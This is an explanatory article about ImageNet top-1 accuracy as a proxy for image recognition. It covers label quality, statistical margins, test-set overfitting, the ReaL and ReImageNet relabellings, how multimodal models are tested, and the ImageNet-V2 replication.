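# ImageNet accuracy as a proxy, and what pretraining on very large datasets shows about generalisation

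## What does ImageNet accuracy measure, and what is it taken to stand for?

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each tagged with the name of an object in it, that researchers use to train and test image-recognition programs. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, led the team that first presented it in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset of the collection. The 2012 version of that subset, which has 1,000 classes of object, remained in use after the contest ended and is called ImageNet-1k, or simply ImageNet. The usual score on it is top-1 accuracy, the share of test photographs for which a model's single best guess matches the recorded label. For more than a decade researchers have reported progress in image recognition as a rise in this number. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win turned the field towards deep learning, scores 56.5%. The best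 model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) scored 82.9%, and later models have passed 90%.

### How the photographs got their labels

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built the dataset. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges sets of English synonyms in a hierarchy, with each breed of dog below "dog". The full collection, now called ImageNet-21k, has about 14.2 million images for 21,841 of these sets. For the first contest the organisers picked 1,000 sets at random, removed the obscure ones and made sure that no class contained another. A year later they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because it was unclear where in a picture the object began and ended. In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to make the task finer. The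 list now has 120 breeds, so dogs make up 12% of the score.

The team searched several image search engines for each class's synonyms, added words from the parent class ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were then given a definition of the class and marked the candidate images that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes required to accept an image depended on the class, since people agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.

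The workers therefore answered a yes-or-no question about one proposed name, rather than choosing the best of 1,000. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, which they report as 99.7% precision. That is good evidence that the named object is somewhere in the picture, but another of the 1,000 names might fit as well or better, a possibility that later audits of the labels have investigated.

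The dataset has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Recht and colleagues point out that the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the three sets are not random samples from a single pool.

### Top-1, top-5 and the validation set

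A photograph with one label may show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, with nothing to indicate which of the two a program should name. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images counted as correct under this rule, and top-1 accuracy counts only the model's most confident guess. The organisers also tried a graded score that penalised mixing up two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the contest kept only top-5.

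Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if any of the model's five guesses matches the label, however unreasonable the other four are. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, imagine a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects from the street behind the dog gets none. Top-5 scores also cluster near 100% (the model with 82.9% top-1 accuracy had 96% top-5), and top-1 became the main figure reported in research papers.

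Those papers almost always report the score on the validation set. The organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test images, and they limited how often a team could submit guesses to the scoring server so that nobody could tune a model to the answers. The validation labels are public, so anyone can score a model against them as often as they like, and researchers also use the same 50,000 images to choose network designs and settings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes that a gain on the validation set usually reflects those particular images rather than image classification in general. "Usually" is a strong claim, and other researchers have checked it by rebuilding the test set from new photographs.

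### How large a lead has to be

Even if every label were perfect and nobody had tuned anything on the validation set, the score would still be an estimate from a finite sample. If a model has probability p of being right on a randomly drawn image, its measured accuracy on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and n = 50,000, that is √(0.09/50,000), or 0.134 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or plus or minus 0.26 points, which is about 131 images. At 80% accuracy the margin is 0.35 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, a model at 90% has a margin of 0.59 points.

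Comparing two models is a slightly different problem, because both are tested on the same images and misclassify many of the same ones. Only the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly help show which is better. Suppose there are 3,000 such images, 6% of the set. A lead of 0.1 points then means that one model classified 1,525 of them correctly and the other 1,475. A fair coin tossed 3,000 times would often produce a split that uneven. With this much disagreement, the lead has to reach about 0.21 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, used a test of this kind to decide which of their networks really differed.

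The contest organisers estimated a confidence interval for each entry by randomly resampling the test images, allowing repeats, at least 20,000 times, rescoring the entry each time and discarding the most extreme scores. In 2014 the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.66%, with a 99.9% interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. The runner-up's error of 7.32% was clearly outside that interval. Third and fourth place, at 8.06% and 8.11%, had intervals that almost coincided, so their order means very little.

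All of these margins cover only one source of error, which is the choice of photographs that happened to be in the set. Training the same network from a different random starting point also shifts the score a little, as do wrong labels and picking the best of many attempts.

### What researchers want the score to stand for

Researchers use a model's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 Flickr photographs to predict, at the least, how well it will do on new images of the same kind. Recht and colleagues describe test error as a stand-in for the error over the whole population of images, and say this assumption underlies essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. Many researchers also expect the score to predict performance on other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues identify an implicit hypothesis in computer vision, untested until then, that a model with a better ImageNet score is necessarily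 better at other visual tasks. Engineers act on this hypothesis when they build an ImageNet-trained network into a system for object detection (finding and boxing every object in a scene) or segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel). People also hope that a high score means a model will cope with changed conditions. Recht and colleagues call it conventional wisdom that the variety in ImageNet, together with claims of human-level accuracy on it, should make these models reliable.

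The organisers did not treat naming an object as proof that a program had found it, since a network might guess "boat" from the water. So in 2011 they added a localisation task, in which an entry also had to draw a box around the object. The two rankings were not always the same. In 2014 GoogLeNet beat the University of Oxford's entry at classification, with 6.7% error against 7.3%, but lost to it at localisation, with 26.4% against 25.3%. Microsoft's entry came third in classification with 8.1% error but had 35.5% error at localisation. A team from Sun Yat-sen University did worse than Microsoft at classification, with 14.4% error, but better at localisation, with 31.9%.

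High ImageNet accuracy is also taken as a sign of practical usefulness, and it brings prestige. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, writes that a record score can help a paper into a top conference. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, she writes that ImageNet has at least nine versions, and that people use them as proxies for a general visual understanding of the world. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) collects further evidence of how far such claims go. ImageNet's creators described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", commentators treated gains on it as steps towards general-purpose AI, and the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the benchmark to inflate its marketing claims.

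Raji and colleagues question ImageNet's construct validity, meaning the fit between a measurement and what people say it measures. The list of classes, which includes 120 breeds of dog, did not come from a theory of vision, and the objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame. An analysis of a 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States and about 1% each to China and India. Another team found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have returned very different pictures for words like "wedding" and "spice". Raji and colleagues do not think a larger dataset would help, because any finite collection reflects somebody's choices. Their title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They recommend benchmarks for narrow, clearly stated tasks, and methods such as audits and error analysis for anything broader.

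This is a convincing case against reading 90% on ImageNet as 90% of sight, but a weaker one against the more modest use of the score as a proxy. A proxy does not have to contain everything it stands for, as long as the two rise and fall together. Experiments on other images and tasks are needed to tell whether they do.

### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka, two philosophers of science, set out what such experiments would have to establish. They borrow from validity theory, the part of psychological testing concerned with what can be concluded from a test score. A score alone supports very little, so researchers have to state their conclusion, list the further assumptions it needs, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the claim that gains on ImageNet are progress in image classification, they find three steps that all have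 to hold.

Generalisation is the step from the 50,000 images to ImageNet-like images in general. It is sound if the test images are independent of the models, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. There are enough images, but after years of reuse it is less certain that they are independent of the models. Extrapolation goes from ImageNet to other image-classification benchmarks, and it needs scores that hold up on other images, classes and metrics. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that absolute scores hold up badly, often dropping sharply after small changes to the images, while the ranking of the models holds up fairly well. The last step, which they call conceptualisation, goes from benchmarks to the task itself, as people ordinarily understand it. It depends mostly on argument about whether the classes and photographs cover what "image classification"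 means, and whether the metric rewards doing it well. They see the single label per image as probably the most basic weakness.

They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more firmly than claims about how good any model is. That seems right, with two limits. The evidence for stable rankings comes from models whose scores are far apart (the sixteen networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%), so it cannot show whether a model at 90.2% is better than one at 90.0%. It also comes largely from networks trained on ImageNet alone, whereas many of the highest scores since then come from networks first trained on hundreds of millions of other images, such as those in JFT, Google's private collections.

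### Pretraining and ways of adapting a model

A neural network is a stack of layers that do simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the task's own data. Pretraining means training first on another dataset, usually a much larger one, and keeping the resulting weights. The pretraining task is called the upstream task, and the tasks researchers then use the model for are called downstream tasks.

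Researchers can carry a pretrained network over to a new task in several ways. In fine-tuning, they replace the last layer, because the new task has different classes, and continue training the whole network on the new data. Kornblith and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 more steps and searched for good settings for each one separately. In a linear probe, researchers keep the network frozen, record its features (the numbers it computes just before its final answer), and train a simple classifier on them. This classifier can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so if it does well, the features must already separate the classes.

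Few-shot testing gives a model only a handful of labelled examples per class, often to train just a linear probe. With ten images per class, the model gets 10,000 labelled ImageNet photographs instead of 1.28 million, so most of its ability has to come from pretraining.

The pretraining effect is the score after pretraining and adaptation minus the score of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) trained from scratch on the task. Without the subtraction, it is easy to credit pretraining with performance that comes from the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned Inception v4, a Google network, from ImageNet weights on a dataset of 196 kinds of car, and it reached 93.3%, compared with 92.7% when trained from scratch. The effect was 0.6 points, and with 8,041 test images the sampling margin on either score alone is nearly as large.

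### Three meanings of overfitting

Whether a gain in ImageNet accuracy is real progress often depends on whether it comes from "overfitting", a word researchers use for at least three different faults.

A network overfits its training set when it fits the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new examples from the same source. For example, it might memorise that one blurred photograph is labelled "whippet", which would not help it recognise other whippets. It could classify every training image correctly but only 70% of the validation images, and that gap would reveal the overfitting.

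Test-set overfitting inflates a score because researchers repeatedly use the same test images to choose models and settings. Recht and colleagues call the difference between a model's error on the test set and its error on the whole population the adaptivity gap. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a network, each with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and publishes the one that does best on the 50,000 validation images. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the published one will score about 90.3% by luck. On new photographs gathered in the same way, it would score about 90%. This inflation occurs even though no test image was used in training, and it cannot be detected from the validation score alone. It is smaller in practice because real versions of one network share most of their mistakes.

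Benchmark-specific fitting means learning patterns that come from how a particular dataset's images were selected and labelled. Since ImageNet's objects tend to sit in the middle of the picture, a network that mostly ignores the edges would lose little accuracy on the validation set or on new photographs gathered in the same way. But it would fail on images from a wildlife camera, where the animal is often half out of the frame.

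## Are the labels good enough to rank today's models?

If a few thousand of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong at random, every model would lose about the same number of points and the ranking would stay much the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when some models have learned the same errors. The validation labels come from much the same process as the 1.28 million training labels, so a model trained on ImageNet can learn a consistent mistake and score points for repeating it on the validation set. This benchmark-specific fitting puts a model that learned its categories elsewhere at a disadvantage, even when it gives the right answer.

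### What the early audits found

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traced many of the errors to the yes-or-no question that the Mechanical Turk workers answered. Workers who did not know that the list has 24 kinds of terrier had little reason to reject a photograph of the wrong terrier, so the search engines' mistakes often stayed in the dataset.

To check the labels, one study took 10,000 validation images, collected candidate names from ten models, and asked new workers to name every object in each picture and pick the main one. The workers found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 images. In 650 of those, most workers picked a main object different from the labelled one. For example, people tend to answer "military uniform" when the label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. Models still gave the ImageNet label on these 650 images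 much more often than picking one of the objects at random would, probably because they had learned which object the label usually refers to.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. They gathered candidate labels from six models. For about half of the images, all six models agreed with the original label, and it was kept unchecked. Five raters judged the candidates for each of the other 24,889 images. The new labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 images. Many images have several labels, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any label for that image.

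Recent progress looked smaller on the ReaL labels. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL. Among the stronger half, it came with 0.51. Some of this drop is expected, because ReaL scores are higher and have less room to rise. ResNet-152, a network near the middle of the pool, had 21.8 points left to gain on the original labels and 15.2 on ReaL, a ratio of 0.70. The slope of 0.51 for the stronger models is still well below that ratio.

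Beyer and colleagues also found direct signs that networks fit patterns specific to ImageNet's labels. They imagined an ideal model that knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so this model would match the label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. VGG-16, a much older network, matched it 60% of the time, so such fitting is not new, but the best recent networks beat the ideal model across most of the 253 ambiguous classes in the comparison.

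By 2022 the best models had passed 90% accuracy, leaving few enough mistakes to examine one by one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* for a network that Google had pretrained on JFT-3B and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images that an earlier team had relabelled, with more than one label accepted for roughly a fifth of them. The network made 676 apparent mistakes, but a panel of five reviewers decided that about 44% of these were correct or unclear, or came from a faulty label. For example, the panel accepted "bagel" for a photograph labelled "dough". Of the 378 real mistakes, about 40% were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

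Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that a review of this kind can only raise a model's score, since nobody checks the images where the model matched a wrong label. They also found that 797 validation images have exact duplicates in the training set, each with a different label from the validation copy.

### The 2026 re-annotation

In August 2026 Volkov, Kisel and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They labelled the images from scratch instead of correcting the old labels. They trained seven annotators in-house, aged 16 to 50, none of them experts in the fine-grained animal classes. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that an annotator could learn a handful at a time.

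Before labelling a group, annotators looked through its photographs, wrote a working definition of each class and settled doubtful cases with the researchers in a group chat. They sometimes renamed a class because its photographs did not match its name. The class "ear, spike", which WordNet defines as a spike of grain, consists almost entirely of corn. They then drew a box around each object and named it, with the help of five boxes suggested by an object detector and the top 20 predictions of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

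The annotators began by labelling every object they could find, but the labels for objects a few dozen pixels wide depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to labelling objects that stand out at first viewing. In a second pass, still under way at publication, annotators see the guesses of multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input and answer in text. Volkov and colleagues expect this pass to make only minor changes.

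Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels. Earlier relabelling projects had put this share between 11% and 22%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the exhaustive labelling they started with.

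The scoring rule is permissive, as ReaL's was. A model's answer is correct if it matches any of the image's labels, or a class that means practically the same thing, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer". Excluding images with no valid class leaves 48,114. One photograph, originally labelled "computer mouse", now has eight labels, including "desk", "T-shirt" and "window shade", and a model that answers "T-shirt" gets full credit. The new scores are therefore unsuitable for comparison with a decade of single-label results. The rule does not seem to make crowded images easy, however. EVA-02, the best ImageNet model on a widely used public leaderboard, scored 91.5% on images with one label, 90.7% on those with two and 92.3% on those with six or more.

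The annotators all have a European background, and they relied on online sources for species that even specialists find hard to tell apart. A wrong definition in the shared table affects every image of that class. The project did not cover the training set, so its definitions describe the validation images and may not fit the images models learned from.

### What happens to the scores

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models of three kinds. Four use ImageNet's training labels. EVA-02 and two Google EfficientNets use them directly. Meta trained DINOv3 without labels, but in this test it classifies a photograph by finding the most similar training images and taking their labels. Google's SigLIP models learned from captioned pictures and choose the class name that fits best. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4, are multimodal language models. The last column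 covers 2,763 images that have one valid label but were originally given a wrong one.

| Model | Kind | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) | Single-label images with a wrong original label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | 35.58 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 89.82 | 90.52 | 36.30 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | 36.74 |
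| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels | 86.49 | 87.69 | 35.87 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Captions | 86.74 | 88.99 | 42.60 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 85.82 | 88.43 | 42.96 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 84.87 | 87.86 | 43.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54 | 77.64 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95 | 77.04 | 45.71 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48 | 74.87 | 45.93 |

Correcting the labels leaves the top two and bottom three models in place but reorders the middle five. Both SigLIP 2 models overtake EfficientNetV2, and DINOv3 falls from fifth to seventh. Those five models lie within 1.3 points of each other on the corrected labels, and several neighbours differ by less than the sampling margin of about 0.3 points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7 but remains large.

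The small differences between the best models depend heavily on images with disputed labels. EVA-02 is right on almost 97% of the images whose original label was valid. About two thirds of its errors fall on the 4,150 images, under 9% of the total, that contain a valid class but were originally given the wrong label. GPT-5.4 makes only about a fifth of its errors on those images, and most of its errors on images whose original label was valid.

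### Why the wrongly labelled images favour other models

EVA-02's total hardly changes because it loses about as many points on the new labels as it gains. It was right on about 43,940 images on the original labels. At most 42,570 of these images can have had a valid original label, since an answer that matched a valid original label still counts as correct on the new labels. So on at least 1,370 images, a third of the 4,150, EVA-02 gave an original label that the annotators judged wrong.

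Good object recognition could hardly explain this. The most likely explanation is that the same mistakes occur in the training set and EVA-02 learned them. If a search for one species returned photographs of another and workers accepted them, some training and validation images will share the same wrong name. A network trained on those images learns to use that name the way the dataset does. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP did not learn their categories directly from ImageNet's labels, so they are less likely to repeat its errors.

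A preliminary study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), also supports this. It covered 625 classes and compared two versions of DINOv3. The version that used the training images and their labels as a reference scored 84.2% on the original labels but only 27.1% on single-label images where those labels were wrong. The version that matched photographs to class names scored lower on the original labels (81.0%) but higher on the wrongly labelled images (36.0%). The second version was also a much smaller network, so the method was not the only difference, but a smaller network would normally do worse on both.

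Volkov and colleagues warn that the models' suggestions may have influenced the annotators. OpenCLIP learned from captions, as SigLIP did, so its list of 20 guesses could bias the new labels towards models of that kind. The second pass could do the same for multimodal models. Kisel and colleagues ran a similar pass on their disputed images, with a guess from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, among the anonymous suggestions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the single-label images among them rose from 34% to 55%. Some of that rise must come from real corrections, as the annotators accepted or added its answer in about half of the cases where it had disagreed with them. But GPT-4o already led EVA-02 on these images by 11 points before the annotators saw any of its guesses. Its own suggestions cannot explain that lead, though OpenCLIP's might explain part of it.

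The annotators may also have replaced labels that were right. In that case a model trained on ImageNet loses a point for a correct answer, and the table counts that answer as a repeated error. One way to check is to use expert labels, as Kisel and colleagues did with 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that a specialist had relabelled. The specialist found 47 of the original labels wrong, partly because nearly all the animals labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, were domestic ferrets. On those 47 images EVA-02 was right 27 times, GPT-4o 35 times and the largest SigLIP 2 model 42 times. The sample is small, but it shows the same pattern without relying on amateur annotators.

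The wrongly labelled photographs are also hard for every model in the table, and none reaches 50% on them. Many of the wrong labels name lookalikes, so a model will sometimes give the wrong label just because it confuses two snakes. Fitting is probably the main reason for the difference between the kinds of model, because the difference also appears with expert labels. How many points fitting accounts for is much less certain, because that depends on the images where the annotators are least reliable.

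### The test protocol

A conventional ImageNet classifier can only choose among the 1,000 classes, but a multimodal language model answers in words, which researchers then have to match to a class. Kisel and colleagues compared the usual ways of doing this in March 2026 and found that the choice of method can matter more than the labels.

GPT-4o scored 99.6% on a sample of 625 images in a multiple-choice test, where it picked from four names and the three wrong options were random. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 names. Multiple choice is the usual format for testing such models, so their scores are a poor guide to how they compare with an ordinary classifier.

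Models given the full list often answer with a name that is not on it. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did so for 27% of the images, and earlier studies marked such answers wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder, a network that turns phrases into lists of numbers, to find the class name closest in meaning to the answer. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels from 43.4% to 52.7%. It reached 62.0% when they gave it no list, asked it to describe the main object freely and matched the description to a class name the same way. GPT-4o did better with the list, scoring 76.4% compared with 70.9% from free descriptions.

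The order of the photographs also affected accuracy. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request. It scored 86.0% when all ten came from the same class and 75.8% when the classes were mixed, because it tended to give every image in a batch the same label. Anyone who ran the validation set in its usual folder order, which groups images by class, could add about ten points without noticing.

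These results suggest that the 13.7-point gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 depends partly on how the models were tested. Volkov and colleagues used free descriptions for every multimodal model, although this method scored GPT-4o about five points lower than the alternative on the corrected labels. The preliminary study gave each model its better method and left out most wild animals. In that study, GPT-4o trailed EVA-02 by 7.7 points on the corrected labels and 13.7 on the original ones. It also counted every answer as correct on images with no valid class, whereas ReImageNet excludes those images. The gap between multimodal models and classifiers is therefore uncertain by several points, although EVA-02 leads under all of these protocols except the easiest multiple-choice tests, which classifiers do not take.

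### Scoring one object at a time

Since ReImageNet has a box around each labelled object, Volkov and colleagues could test whether models recognise the object itself or depend on the rest of the scene. They cut out every box, which gave 96,051 crops that covered a third of the original image on average. EVA-02 scored 58.0% on the crops, 33.5 points lower than on whole images. Gemma 4, the only multimodal model in this test, scored 59.7%, a drop of 15.7 points, and the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 71.4%, a drop of 17.6 points.

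Tight crops are often small and blurry, unlike the whole pictures that the networks were trained on. In a second version, the researchers expanded each box as far as it would go without touching another box, and discarded boxes that already overlapped. This left 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labelled object and covering 82% of the image on average. A model has to name that object, so the permissive scoring rule no longer helps. The largest SigLIP 2 model came first with 78.9%, ahead of EVA-02 with 77.8% and Gemma 4 with 65.8%.

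EVA-02 leads that SigLIP 2 model by 2.4 points on whole images with corrected labels, but trails it by 1.1 points on images cropped to a single object. The reversal could come from EVA-02's greater reliance on the surroundings, or from its knowledge of which object in a scene the ImageNet label usually names, which doesn't help when only one object remains. The crop test can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make EVA-02's lead partly specific to ImageNet's photographs.

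### Datasets built from ImageNet

Researchers have made many other test sets with ImageNet's classes, mostly to test models on unfamiliar images. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels six of them contain. They took images where GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 model gave the same answer, assuming that two such different models seldom make the same mistake, and counted how often the label differed from that answer. To allow for shared mistakes, they subtracted the rate at which the two models agreed on a wrong answer on ImageNet, measured with the corrected labels.

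On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong, the two models agreed on 3,541 images and contradicted the label on 14.8% of those. On ImageNet, they contradicted the label on 2.6% of the images they agreed on. The difference of 12.2 percentage points amounts to 433 images, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A. By the same method, at least 5.6% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and at least 4.4% in ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues gathered. For the other three sets, the figure was between 1.5% and 2.3%.

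Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds because they ignore every image on which the two models disagree. But the calculation assumes that the models share mistakes no more often on the new images than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for a set like ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen to be difficult, so some of the excess may be real errors by both models.

Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) is a more direct check. Guo points out that a test set built from images that models get wrong will also collect mislabelled images, because a correct answer to those is marked wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the validation set and used ReImageNet to check the labels. Of the images that one ordinary network got wrong, 28% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% of the 1,892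 were correctly labelled photographs of one object, which is what a maker of hard tests would want.

Many images in ImageNet-Hard have wrong labels. The dataset contains images that CLIP, OpenAI's picture-and-caption model, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops, and about half of its 10,980 images come from the ImageNet validation set. Guo matched that half to ReImageNet and found that 32% have no correct label among the answers ImageNet-Hard accepts. For the other half, a single annotator who saw none of the models' answers put the share at 41%.

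The labels in ImageNet-A were much better. The same annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the images, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%, about the rate in ImageNet itself. After the automatic selection, people picked out clear photographs of a single object, which probably removed many of the errors. The estimate is imprecise because the annotator marked 60 of the 200 sampled images as unclear. Two multimodal models that Guo used as judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed on an error in only 4% of the ImageNet-A images they were given, and missed nearly all the errors that the annotator found.

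The two large relabellings of ImageNet do not agree very well. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, which is more than the share of labels marked wrong in ReImageNet. On a random sample, ReImageNet confirmed only 36% of the errors that ReaL identified. Many of these disagreements cancel out in a model's total score, though not for every model. EVA-02 scores 91.4% on both sets of labels and GPT-5.4's score differs by only 0.1 points, but Qwen3-VL's differs by 0.9.

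On ImageNet-Hard, corrected labels changed accuracy more than rank. Guo's most lenient scoring, which accepts the corrected labels as well as the original one, raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring, which accepts only classes that are in the picture, raised it just from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. Comparisons between kinds of model were less stable. Guo measured how far 22 picture-and-caption models scored above or below what their ImageNet accuracy would predict. After correction, they went from 3.7 points below to 2.1 points above on ImageNet-Hard as a whole. On the half with human-checked labels, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

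## Has a decade of tuning on one test set inflated the scores?

Even with corrected labels, the scores may be inflated because researchers tune their networks on the same validation photographs that they report results on. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives examples of how routine this is. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building networks, scores a network on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. The code released with three influential image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, calls the validation set the "test" set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) instead recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

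### How much harm reuse could do

Publishing only the best score from many attempts inflates it slightly, but using earlier scores to design the next attempt can inflate it far more. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compare the two effects in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If researchers choose k models before anyone looks at a test set of n images, the largest gap between any model's test accuracy and its true accuracy is of the order of √(log k/n). With 50,000 images, that is about 1.1 percentage points for 500 models and only 1.7 points for a million. If each model can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the gap can grow to the order of √(k/n), which is 10 points for 500 models.

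Reaching the larger figure takes a deliberate strategy. On a test with two classes, someone could generate 500 sets of random answers, keep the sets that score a little above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The vote adds up their small advantages, so the combination scores above 50% on this test set, but it is still right only half the time on new images. Nobody builds an ImageNet model this way, but using validation scores to choose which networks to combine is a milder version of the same strategy. Researchers have tested far more than 500 models on ImageNet, so in theory its scores could be badly inflated.

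### Rebuilding the validation set

Recht and colleagues checked this by scoring published models on photographs that nobody had tuned on. They repeated the steps that produced the original validation set, searching Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and showing them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who accepted it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation images, so that selection frequencies could be measured for both sets. For each class, the researchers picked ten new images whose frequencies matched those of the original images, and they removed any wrong labels by hand. These 10,000 images are called ImageNet-V2.

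A model could do worse on the new images for several reasons. Let S be the original test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations of images that they come from. If L is the model's error rate, the change in error splits into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

The adaptivity gap, L(S) − L(D), is negative if tuning on the original test set has made the error on it lower than the error on the whole population. The distribution gap, L(D) − L(D′), is negative if the new population is harder for the model. The generalisation gap, L(D′) − L(S′), comes from which new images happened to be sampled. Only this last gap has a known likely range. With 10,000 images, it is within about 1 point of zero 95% of the time and within about 2 points 99.99% of the time.

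All the models lost far more than that. Their top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, as the table shows for seven of them.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
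| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Nobody can measure the error on a whole population, so for a single model there is no way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues therefore looked at how the drop varied across models. They found that the scores lie close to a straight line:

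new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the test set, since their designers built on years of earlier results. If a fifth of a 10-point improvement on the original images came from such adaptation, accuracy on new images would improve by about 8 points, giving a slope of 0.8. The actual improvement on new images was about 11 points, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19.

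This is good evidence against the most worrying possibility, that recent progress exists only on the validation set. It does not rule out inflation altogether. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could have raised every model's score by the same amount without changing the slope.

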